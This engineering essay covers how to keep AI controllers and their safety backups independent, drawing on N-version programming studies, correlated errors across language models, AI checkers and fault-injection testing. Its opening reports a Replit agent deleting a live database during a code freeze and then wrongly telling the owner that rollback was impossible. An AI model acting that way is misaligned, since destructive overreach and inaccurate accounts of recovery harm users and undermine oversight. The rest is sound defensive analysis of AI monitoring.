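Nine months before the PocketOS incident, an AI agent made by the software platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. Lemkin had been building an app with the agent for nine days, entirely on Replit, according to an interview quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

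The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore an earlier version of the database. He tried anyway and wrote, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reports that he later suspected the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options.

Replit had not kept the test and live databases apart, so an agent doing development work could reach live data. But the command that deleted the live data could not reach the database's history. The history was on the same platform as the database, so a failure of Replit itself, or a command that removed the whole project, might still have destroyed both. PocketOS, by contrast, had a separate test environment, but its snapshots disappeared with the live volume.

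After the incident, Replit began separating test and live databases automatically and improved its rollback system. It also added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. It announced optional daily backups of live databases in its release notes for September 4, 2026.

Even with a working backup, Lemkin could easily have lost the data by believing the agent's claim that recovery was impossible and starting again. The owner therefore needs a way to see and restore the backups without going through the agent.

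## Separately written software that fails on the same inputs

Giving a backup its own wires, network, login and power supply can keep faults in the main system from reaching it. Both systems can still fail at the same moment if their software goes wrong in the same situation. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed a remedy called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, the programs run side by side, and the system follows the majority. The calculations behind this method assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

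### The Knight-Leveson experiment

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Their students wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine. Each program read up to 100 radar points, checked 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use textbooks but could not consult each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove faults that several programs shared.

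Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. On each input, they compared a program's 241 yes-or-no results with those of a heavily tested reference program and counted any difference as a failure. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

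To find out how many joint failures chance alone would produce, they used each program's own failure rate. If the programs fail independently with probabilities p₁ to p₂₇, the chance that none fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇)

If the programs failed independently, the chance that two or more would fail on the same input would be 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the chance that none fails and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. Over a million inputs, this comes to about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The real count was about ten times as high, which put it 100 standard deviations above the prediction. A gap of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

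About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a line in two ways. In an early analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them.

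Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. They called its programming process casual, its programs small and its 200 acceptance tests far too few for life-critical software. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own published experiments, and that the 200 tests were only a screen after the students' own testing. They added that the critics' later study had counted identical faults but never tested whether failures were independent. Their best evidence was a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities. One of the critics took part in that study, which used a method close to the critics' own and also found that failures were not independent.

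Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, objected that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the wrong answers match. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority has still failed to do its job, which is true of an aircraft in flight. Joseph's objection is stronger for a machine that can stop safely, such as a train. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways ran two programs side by side and turned the signals red whenever they disagreed. The 1,255 joint failures overstate the danger for such a system, although two programs that both get a yes-or-no result wrong will always match, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

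### Why unrelated programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how programs with nothing in common can fail together. Imagine everyone who might have written the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of their programs that would fail on it, which is a measure of how difficult the input is. If engineers pick two of these programs at random, each fails on x with probability θ(x), and both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

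P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term, the square of the average failure probability, is the probability that both versions fail if their failures are independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty across inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, which almost never happens.

Suppose two separately written programs each have a 1% chance of failing on any input in the same tenth of inputs, and no chance of failing on the rest. Each program's average failure probability is 0.1%, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million. Instead, both fail on 0.01% of that tenth, or one input in 100,000, ten times as often. If the same average came from 1% of inputs, each with a 10% chance of failure, both would fail together 100 times as often as if their failures were independent.

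This matters for a backup because it is needed only after the main system has failed. In the first example, the second program fails on one in 1,000 inputs overall but on one in 100 of the inputs where the first has failed, because the first program fails only on hard inputs. Engineers who tested only the backup would underestimate the accident rate tenfold. A larger β in the beta-factor model can account for this, but the model gives no reason to expect a larger β when the channels share no parts.

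Eckhardt and Lee also calculated the effect on majority voting, using a hypothetical but plausible spread of difficulty across inputs. Using five versions reduced failures by a factor of about 100, but the factor would have been more than 100,000 if the versions had failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 versions, compared with five if failures were independent. On inputs that more than half of all programmers would get wrong, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

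### Errors that AI models share

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that AI companies train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same base models and test against the same benchmarks. Models from different companies may therefore be no more separate than students who took similar courses.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. They used data from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the other 349 models and about 12,000 questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the second, where it would give 13%. Pairs from the same company agreed more, and so did pairs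 of more accurate models, even from different companies. Some of this agreement is expected because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but a checker that makes the same mistake as the model it checks is still of little use.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models more recent than those in that study, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those problems. A standard statistical model, fitted to how often pairs of models failed together, predicted only about 2%. Comparing models two at a time therefore seems to understate how often a whole group fails together. However, 17 cases is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong.

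### Language models as programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

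| | Students, 1986 | AI models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Joint failures if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Actual joint failures | 1,255 | 429 |

One very poor program makes the excess of joint failures look misleadingly mild compared with 1986, because it accounts for roughly three-quarters of the 115 joint failures predicted if the programs failed independently. Among the Pascal programs alone, fewer than three joint failures were predicted, and 419 occurred.

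Most of the failing programs contained the same geometric mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by models from several companies.

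A single specification with a few tricky clauses may not be typical. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems and twelve models, mostly small or older ones such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. They calculated how much voting would improve reliability if failures were independent, then measured the actual improvement. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the calculated gain, but only 24% when one model had written all five.

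Using several programming languages helped a little, and varying the prompt hardly helped, even with a request for an unconventional solution. Failures coincided more often on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This is a problem for backups, which usually have to act in unusual conditions.

It is unclear whether better models will reduce the problem. Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models, while Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors. But Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs fail on the same tests, whereas Kim and colleagues measured whether two wrong answers match.

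### An AI and its backup

People often propose having a second AI check the first. Kim and colleagues tried this by having one model grade others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

Using a different model for the second review may help somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from the other model being a better reviewer, rather than from using two different models. The study is small, and Song reports problems with some of the records.

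Planted errors are also probably easier for a checker to catch than the controller's own errors, which cluster on inputs that AI models find hard. If a checker caught 90% of planted errors but only 40% of real ones, it would miss 600 of every 1,000 real errors, rather than the 100 expected from the test on planted errors. The checker's score on real errors is therefore the one to use, though a good controller makes few of them to test with.

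Software in both channels can share a fault even when neither channel runs an AI model. Suppose the heated vessel now has a programmable cut-out, and engineers use one AI model to write both the control program and the cut-out program. A thermocouple measures only the difference in temperature between its tip and its terminals, so each program has to add the temperature of the terminals. If the model omits this step in both programs and the terminals are at 25 °C, both channels read about 25 degrees low. As with the single faulty probe, the cut-out would act only after the liquid had passed its danger point. Separate computers and power supplies would not prevent this. A test that feeds in voltages from a standard thermocouple table would not reveal the error either, because those tables are for terminals at 0 °C.

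Having another company's model write the cut-out program would reduce this risk, but the circle mistake shows that it would not remove it. A separate specification probably helps more. If both programs follow one document that leaves out the terminals, changing the programmer may not help. A short specification for the cut-out, written by someone who starts from the hazard and the probe's data sheet, could reveal the omission.

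Two channels that read the same sensor are an extreme case of the Eckhardt-Lee model, because a wrong reading is an input on which almost every program fails. Suppose two programs each fail independently on one demand in 1,000, and a wrong reading from the shared sensor makes both fail on one demand in 10,000. Without the sensor errors, both programs would fail together about once in a million demands. With them, the figure is about 101, and more diverse software could remove only one of those failures. A second sensor of the same type protects against most random breakdowns but not against errors caused by the surroundings, since glare that blinds one camera will usually blind the one next to it. A radar or laser scanner has different weaknesses from a camera.

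### The case for diversity

Diversity can still reduce failures when programs do not fail independently, and Knight and Leveson never claimed otherwise. In the example where a tenth of inputs are hard, a second program still cuts failures from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three from their 48 programs, and voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

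A backup that can bring the machine to its safe state on its own also avoids the risk in voting that two bad programs will outvote a good one. A poor backup of this kind mainly adds unnecessary stops.

A stronger objection is that money for several programs might be better spent on one excellent program and thorough testing. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, the best single model, GPT-OSS, was more reliable than any combination. In the repeat of the 1986 experiment, none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's coding agent failed. But it is hard to know in advance which program is excellent, and Ron and colleagues needed a million tests and a trusted reference program to find out.

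The most promising kind of diversity gives the backup a different and simpler task. Controller A and backup B then each have their own difficulty, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance measures how much the inputs that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other. It can be zero or, unlike a variance, negative. Suppose a tenth of inputs are hard for each channel, again with a 1% chance of failure on each hard input. If the two sets of hard inputs are the same, both channels fail on one input in 100,000. If the sets overlap only by chance, both channels fail on one input in a million, as independence predicts. If the sets do not overlap, the channels never fail together.

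This is a good argument for simple backup controllers, such as those in the Simplex architecture. An unusual mixture of chemicals may cause a neural network to mispredict how fast a vessel will heat up, but it doesn't affect a circuit that compares one temperature with a fixed limit. The circuit has its own hard inputs, such as readings from a probe slowed by a crust. If the mixture that causes the network's error also leaves the crust, the covariance is positive again, and engineers are more likely to discover this by studying the chemistry than by comparing the two designs.

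Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot justify assuming that two programs fail independently at the extremely low failure rates the most demanding uses require. They also argue that the other arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to take it for granted. A claim that two diverse channels fail together less than once in a billion hours therefore depends mostly on judgement about which inputs each channel is likely to get wrong.

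## How separation is tested

Testing starts with a dependent failure analysis, because engineers can't test a connection they have overlooked. The engineer lists everything the AI and the backup share, works out how each item could make both fail, and records the barrier that should prevent it. Shared wires, memory and power supplies are easier to test than mistaken assumptions built into both systems, because an engineer can deliberately cause a fault on the AI's side and observe the effect on the backup.

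### A warehouse robot on paper

Suppose a robot carries shelves around a warehouse at up to 2 metres per second. An AI planner chooses the route and sends speed commands to the motor drives. A separate stop circuit has its own laser scanner near the floor. When something enters a zone in front of the robot, the circuit opens a relay, which cuts power to the drives and lets springs clamp the brakes.

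*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) describes two standard methods of failure analysis. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from a fault in one component and works up to its effect on the whole system. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works down to its causes. For example, a robot hits a person only if its planner drives it at them and its stop circuit also fails, so the tree has two branches. Any cause that appears under both branches needs a barrier.

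| Shared item | How it could defeat both | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | A short circuit in the AI computer lowers the voltage, and the scanner restarts while the robot is moving | The relay opens whenever the scanner stops working |
| Diagnostic cable | A fault puts battery voltage on the AI's end, and it reaches the stop circuit | An optical isolation device |
| Speed reading | The planner reports a low speed, so the scanner watches too short a zone | The stop circuit has its own wheel sensor |
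| Motor drives | A drive jams at full power and ignores all commands | The relay cuts the drive's supply, and the brakes clamp |
| Cabinet | A fan fails, and both sets of electronics overheat | A temperature switch that also opens the relay |
| Settings | A technician enters the wrong wheel diameter on both sides | A second person measures the stopping distance |
| Surroundings | Camera and scanner both miss a low black pallet | A bumper switch stops the robot on contact |

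The speed reading is probably the easiest item to miss. With brakes that slow it by 2 m/s², the robot needs 1 metre to stop from full speed. A zone of 1.8 metres leaves 0.8 metres, or 0.4 seconds, to detect the obstacle and apply the brakes. A zone that long would cause needless stops in a narrow aisle at walking pace or below, so designers shorten it to half a metre, for example. If the planner chooses the zone, one wrong number from the AI can leave the robot at full speed with a zone shorter than its braking distance, even though every part of the stop circuit works.

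Something outside the machine can weaken two layers of protection at once. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a car whose tracking and crash protection both work differently for trucks and passenger cars, so both layers can be weak in the same collision.

The list would be much longer if the planner and the stop program ran on one chip. Separate partitions on a chip still share caches, interconnects and memory, according to *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026).

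Even specialists can overlook shared hardware. Costa, Martins and Pinto (2025) write in *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* that most earlier research on interference concentrated on the cache, the bus and main memory. They tested the IOMMU, a unit that keeps programs apart by stopping devices such as AI accelerators from reaching memory not assigned to them. When devices competed for the IOMMU, small data transfers took up to 1.79 times as long. The board they tested belongs to the same chip family that Nesti and colleagues used for the pendulum.

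### Electrical tests

Engineers can bench-test the isolation device on the diagnostic cable before the robot is built. The nuclear industry has a detailed procedure for this. IEEE 384, the US standard on the independence of nuclear safety circuits, defines the maximum credible voltage or current as the worst that could appear in a circuit, given where it runs, what it connects to and how it could plausibly fail. The NRC endorsed the 1992 edition in Regulatory Guide 1.75 (2005), and IEEE (2018) has since revised the standard.

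NRC's *Guidance on Application and Qualification of Isolation Devices* (2016) describes how to apply that worst case. The tester puts the fault voltage across the output terminals on the non-safety side, then between each of those terminals and ground, and holds it until the readings on the safety side settle. The tester also applies surges to the device's power terminals. The device passes if nothing on the safety side changes enough to harm the safety function. It must not need power from the non-safety side to work, and if it bursts, smoke and solder must not cross the barrier.

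Testers have to set a numerical limit for what counts as harmful before the test starts. For the heated vessel's temperature probe, a limit of 0.1 millivolts would keep the error to about 2.5 degrees.

Testing isolators only at the highest voltage can miss faults that they let through at lower voltages. NRC's *Issue 142* records a concern NRC staff raised in 1987 that some isolators performed acceptably at the maximum credible level but let significant voltage or current through at lower levels. A plausible reason is that a fuse or surge arrester cuts off a large fault but not a smaller one. An NRC test programme then measured how much energy passed through isolators at voltages up to the maximum.

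The agency closed the issue without new requirements because isolators had worked well in service. It added that this experience came partly from plants with mostly electromechanical controls and might not apply to digital ones. For the robot, raising the voltage in steps from zero would be sensible, since it takes little more work than a single test at the highest voltage.

Under Regulatory Guide 1.75, a fuse or breaker can also serve as an isolation device, but only if the one nearest the fault cuts off the fault before any protection further upstream trips. This must hold even if every non-safety load fails at once. Staff must also test the breakers and inspect the fuses at every refuelling. On the robot, the AI computer's fuse must blow before the battery's main fuse does.

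The next tests subject the complete robot to surges, dips and full loss of supply. With Forsmark's surge in mind, the engineer first works out the highest voltage this robot can produce. That may come from the charger or from the motors, which feed current back into the battery circuit when they brake.

Partial dips in power need the most runs, because a full loss of power clamps the brakes. The engineer varies how deep each dip is, how long it lasts and when it begins, including during start-up. To pass, the robot must always have either a working stop circuit or clamped brakes. When the power returns, it must stay still until somebody resets it.

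### Crashing and overloading the AI computer

The engineer times the backup by pushing a dummy leg into the zone and measuring how long the relay takes to open. The braking distance left 0.4 seconds for everything else, so a limit of 0.3 seconds would leave some time for the springs to act. The engineer repeats the test with the AI computer idle, fully loaded, out of memory, restarting and switched off. The times under load should also match the idle times, because a slowdown reveals a connection between the AI computer and the backup even when every run is within the limit.

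A system with a separate processor can still fail a separation test. In *QFabric*, Bhattacharya and Chakraborty (2026) tested a board that has a Linux processor and a separate microcontroller for time-critical work. They timed 120,000 calls to five small programs, running the programs on either processor while the Linux side was idle, busy or running urgent competing work. In the worst condition, the slowest 1% of calls to the microcontroller took 400 milliseconds or more, compared with 17 milliseconds for calls that stayed on Linux.

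Every call to the microcontroller passed through programs on the Linux side, so problems there delayed the microcontroller's responses more than Linux's own, even though the microcontroller had not slowed down. A stop circuit that reads its own sensor and never waits for Linux should avoid this delay, but Bhattacharya and Chakraborty did not test one.

Yen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Jiao*, measured interference in an industrial robot arm whose control loop runs 1,000 times a second on the same chip as its vision software. In ten minutes, the timing of 24,442 cycles, or about 2%, was off by more than 50 microseconds. When a hypervisor separated the two programs under the same workload, no cycle was off by that much. Even without the hypervisor, the arm never missed a whole cycle, so whether the 24,442 deviations count as failures depends on the limit the engineer has set.

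Yen and colleagues also built a separate safety partition that can cut the arm's motors and apply its brakes, but they timed the control loop and not the safety partition. They ran an ordinary workload and introduced no faults. *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) describes an earlier, preliminary fault test of Jailhouse, the hypervisor they used. The test flipped single bits while Jailhouse ran Linux beside a small real-time operating system. A limited number of those flips halted a processor while the real-time side was running.

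### Faulty messages

If the scanner reports to the relay over a network, the engineer inserts a device that drops, delays, repeats and alters messages. The black-channel checks used in chemical plants should detect all of these faults, and the engineer checks whether the equipment then reacts in time.

The response to a message fault may reasonably depend on how long the fault lasts. In the design by Yen and colleagues, the controller discards a single corrupted message and asks for it again, but stops the arm if corruption continues. Late messages first put the arm into a restricted mode and then stop it. If messages stop altogether, the safety partition cuts the motors. Yen and colleagues have not yet tested these responses by injecting message faults.

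For the warehouse robot, the relay must open within the 0.4-second allowance whenever valid, recent readings stop arriving. Delaying every message by a constant two seconds is a particularly useful test because the gaps between messages still look normal, so a controller that times only the gaps can't detect the delay. It needs a time stamp in each message to detect that the reading is old.

A checksum will nearly always reveal random damage to a message, so the engineer should also send messages that are correct in form but false, such as "zone clear" when the dummy is in the zone. If the relay accepts them, it depends on whatever can produce such messages, and the AI computer should not be able to produce them.

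### The worst command at the worst moment

The AI planner may never give its worst command during a test, so the engineer replaces it with a program that does. The program orders full speed just as the dummy reaches the edge of the zone, while the robot carries its heaviest load down a slope on worn brakes. If these conditions reduce the braking to 1.2 m/s², the robot needs 1.67 metres to stop. The 1.8-metre zone then leaves the stop circuit less than 0.1 seconds to respond, so the circuit would fail this test even if it always met its 0.3-second limit.

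*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies the same idea to a simulated car. The car receives false high-level commands near decision points and the edges of restricted zones, where the monitor must detect the error while recovery is still possible.

The clearest figures on a shared input come from Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*. They ran 360 simulations of OpenPilot, a driver assistance program that people can add to ordinary cars. They corrupted its estimate of the distance to the car ahead by 10 to 38 metres in 120 runs, its steering estimate in another 120, and both in the rest. Without a backup, every run ended in an accident.

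They then added automatic emergency braking. It prevented all 120 accidents caused by distance faults when it had an independent source of distance data, but only 23 when it used the same corrupted data as OpenPilot.

Testing the backups together also revealed a conflict that testing them one at a time would have missed. When both estimates were wrong, a simulated driver acting alone prevented 69% of the accidents. Adding emergency braking and command checks reduced this to about 50%, because the braking system had priority and overrode the driver's steering. The simulation also gave the braking system perfect independent data, which no real sensor can provide.

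### Checking that the fault happened

A passing result is evidence only if the injected fault took effect. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) injected faults into simulated robot arms controlled by learned models. One fault made an arm let go of an object before the receiver was ready, and another delayed the commands to one arm. They checked the simulator's records in every run to see whether the intended fault had occurred. Of 74 combinations of task, model and fault, 63 produced valid evidence. Without that check, the other 11 might have been counted as successes.

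In 82 valid runs, the robot completed its task but broke a safety rule. A warehouse test that checks only whether the shelf arrives would miss such violations.

The program that injects a fault should keep its own log, as in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), which covers faults between software agents and their tools. The engineer can then compare the injected faults with those the robot's own monitoring detected. It also helps to inject one fault per run at a random moment. *Resilient Virtualized Systems Using ReHype* (2021) describes hypervisor tests in which the injector waited for a random number of instructions, up to 20,000, before flipping a bit in a processor register.

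Tests need fault-free runs as much as runs with injected faults. OpenPilot crashed in 10 of 20 fault-free runs in which the car ahead suddenly stopped, so a crash in that scenario is weak evidence that an injected fault caused it.

The comparison also has to be fair. An earlier release of the QFabric work reported that moving programs to the microcontroller cut the longer delays by 36.6%. Bhattacharya and Chakraborty later found that that release had combined timings from a busy Linux processor with those from an idle microcontroller board. It had also started a new Linux process for every call, which made Linux look much slower than it was. The improvement disappeared once they corrected both errors. Timing the robot's stop circuit only while the AI computer is idle would be a similar mistake.

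### What 3,000 clean injections support

Suppose each injected fault has a probability p of crossing to the backup. The chance that none of n independent injections crosses is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the highest crossing rate that a clean campaign leaves plausible at 95% confidence, which is approximately

p = 3/n

A test in which none of 3,000 injected faults crosses into the backup system supports a crossing rate below about one in 1,000. If one fault crosses, the limit rises to about one in 630.

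Stricter claims take much longer to test. In the earlier example, a robotaxi's two power supplies needed a shared-failure rate below one in 10,000. Showing this would take 30,000 clean fault injections. At two minutes each, including a restart, testing would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks without a break.

The limit also holds only for the kinds of fault in the sample. If 2,900 of the 3,000 injections are flipped bits and 100 are voltage dips, the limit for dips alone is 3%. The test gives no information about overheating, which was not tested. The overall limit applies to real faults only if they occur in roughly the same proportions as the injected ones.

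Repeating the same test provides weaker evidence than running the same number of different tests. The 120 successful emergency stops in the OpenPilot study would support a failure rate below 2.5% if the stops were independent, but they came from 12 situations repeated ten times each. The robot-arm study has a similar weakness. It recorded no large timing errors in ten minutes, which would rule out only a rate above about one every 200 seconds if such errors occurred at random, and a different workload could produce more.

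### Testing again after a change

An update to the AI can invalidate an earlier separation test even if the backup is unchanged. A larger model may draw more current, give off more heat and send more traffic to memory, and it may command speeds that the old one never used. A new network link is one more thing the two sides share, and it may provide a way to change the backup's settings.

A forgotten maintenance bypass is dangerous because the machine seems to work normally. Suppose a technician bridges the safety relay's contacts to move a robot with a broken scanner, then forgets to remove the bridge. The planner still drives well, and the repaired scanner reports no fault. Only a complete test, which puts an obstacle in the scanner's zone and checks that the brakes clamp, would reveal the mistake.

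The engineer doesn't have to repeat every test after each change, because the list of shared items shows which ones to run again. A new model requires repeating the battery, cabinet temperature, timing and worst-command tests, but not the test of the isolation device on the diagnostic cable. Changes to settings need the same attention as changes to software. Yen and colleagues warn that customers often adjust a robot's force limits and motor-control settings after delivery, and both are critical to safety.

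Radics LLC's *RadICS Topical Report* includes the NRC's 2020 evaluation of three input modules that the company added to a reactor protection platform the agency had already approved. The company built a new test specimen and hired outside laboratories to test its isolation and its resistance to surges, heat and earthquakes. NRC staff confirmed that the specimen contained all the new modules, and agreed that four departures from requirements and one anomaly during testing did not affect the results. Each plant that buys the equipment must still check that its own voltages stay within the tested limits.

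The main checks for an assessor of the warehouse robot are whether the tested version is the one on the warehouse floor, whether the engineers set the pass limits before they saw the results, and what happened to the runs that failed. Tracing a few cables by hand also helps, because a drawing won't show a forgotten bridge across a relay. IEC 61508 requires more independence from assessors as the safety function becomes more critical, and at the strictest level they must come from a separate organisation.

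### Whether tests can establish independence

One fault confirmed to have spread from the AI to the backup is enough to show that the backup is not free from interference. A test campaign that finds no such fault is much weaker evidence of separation, partly because injecting faults into the AI tests only whether they spread. To test a common cause of failure, the engineer has to apply it to the AI and the backup at the same time, for example by heating the whole cabinet. Fault injection can't reveal some common causes at all, such as the hidden defects that NRC staff warn can exist in redundant parts of a digital safety system.

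Strict independence is also very hard to measure. Suppose the backup normally fails on one demand in 1,000, but on two in 1,000 after an AI failure. In 3,000 tests under each condition, an engineer would expect about three backup failures normally and six after an AI failure, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Narrower claims can have stronger support when there is a physical reason for them. An optical fibre conducts no current, so NRC staff credit the material with inherent isolation. A voltage test then confirms what engineers already have good reason to believe.

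For software, a mathematical proof can play a similar role, because it covers every case in the model, not just a sample. *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* (2022) says formal methods appear to be the most comprehensive way to verify isolation, but that no existing method covers every component of a partitioning hypervisor. A proof that leaves out the IOMMU, for instance, would not rule out the delays that Costa and colleagues measured.

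Tests can support a claim of freedom from interference, but only for the routes and faults that engineers tried. The stronger claim of independence also depends on a complete list of the items that the AI and backup systems share. Anyone who publishes fault-injection tests that found no interference should include that list, with the untested items on it.
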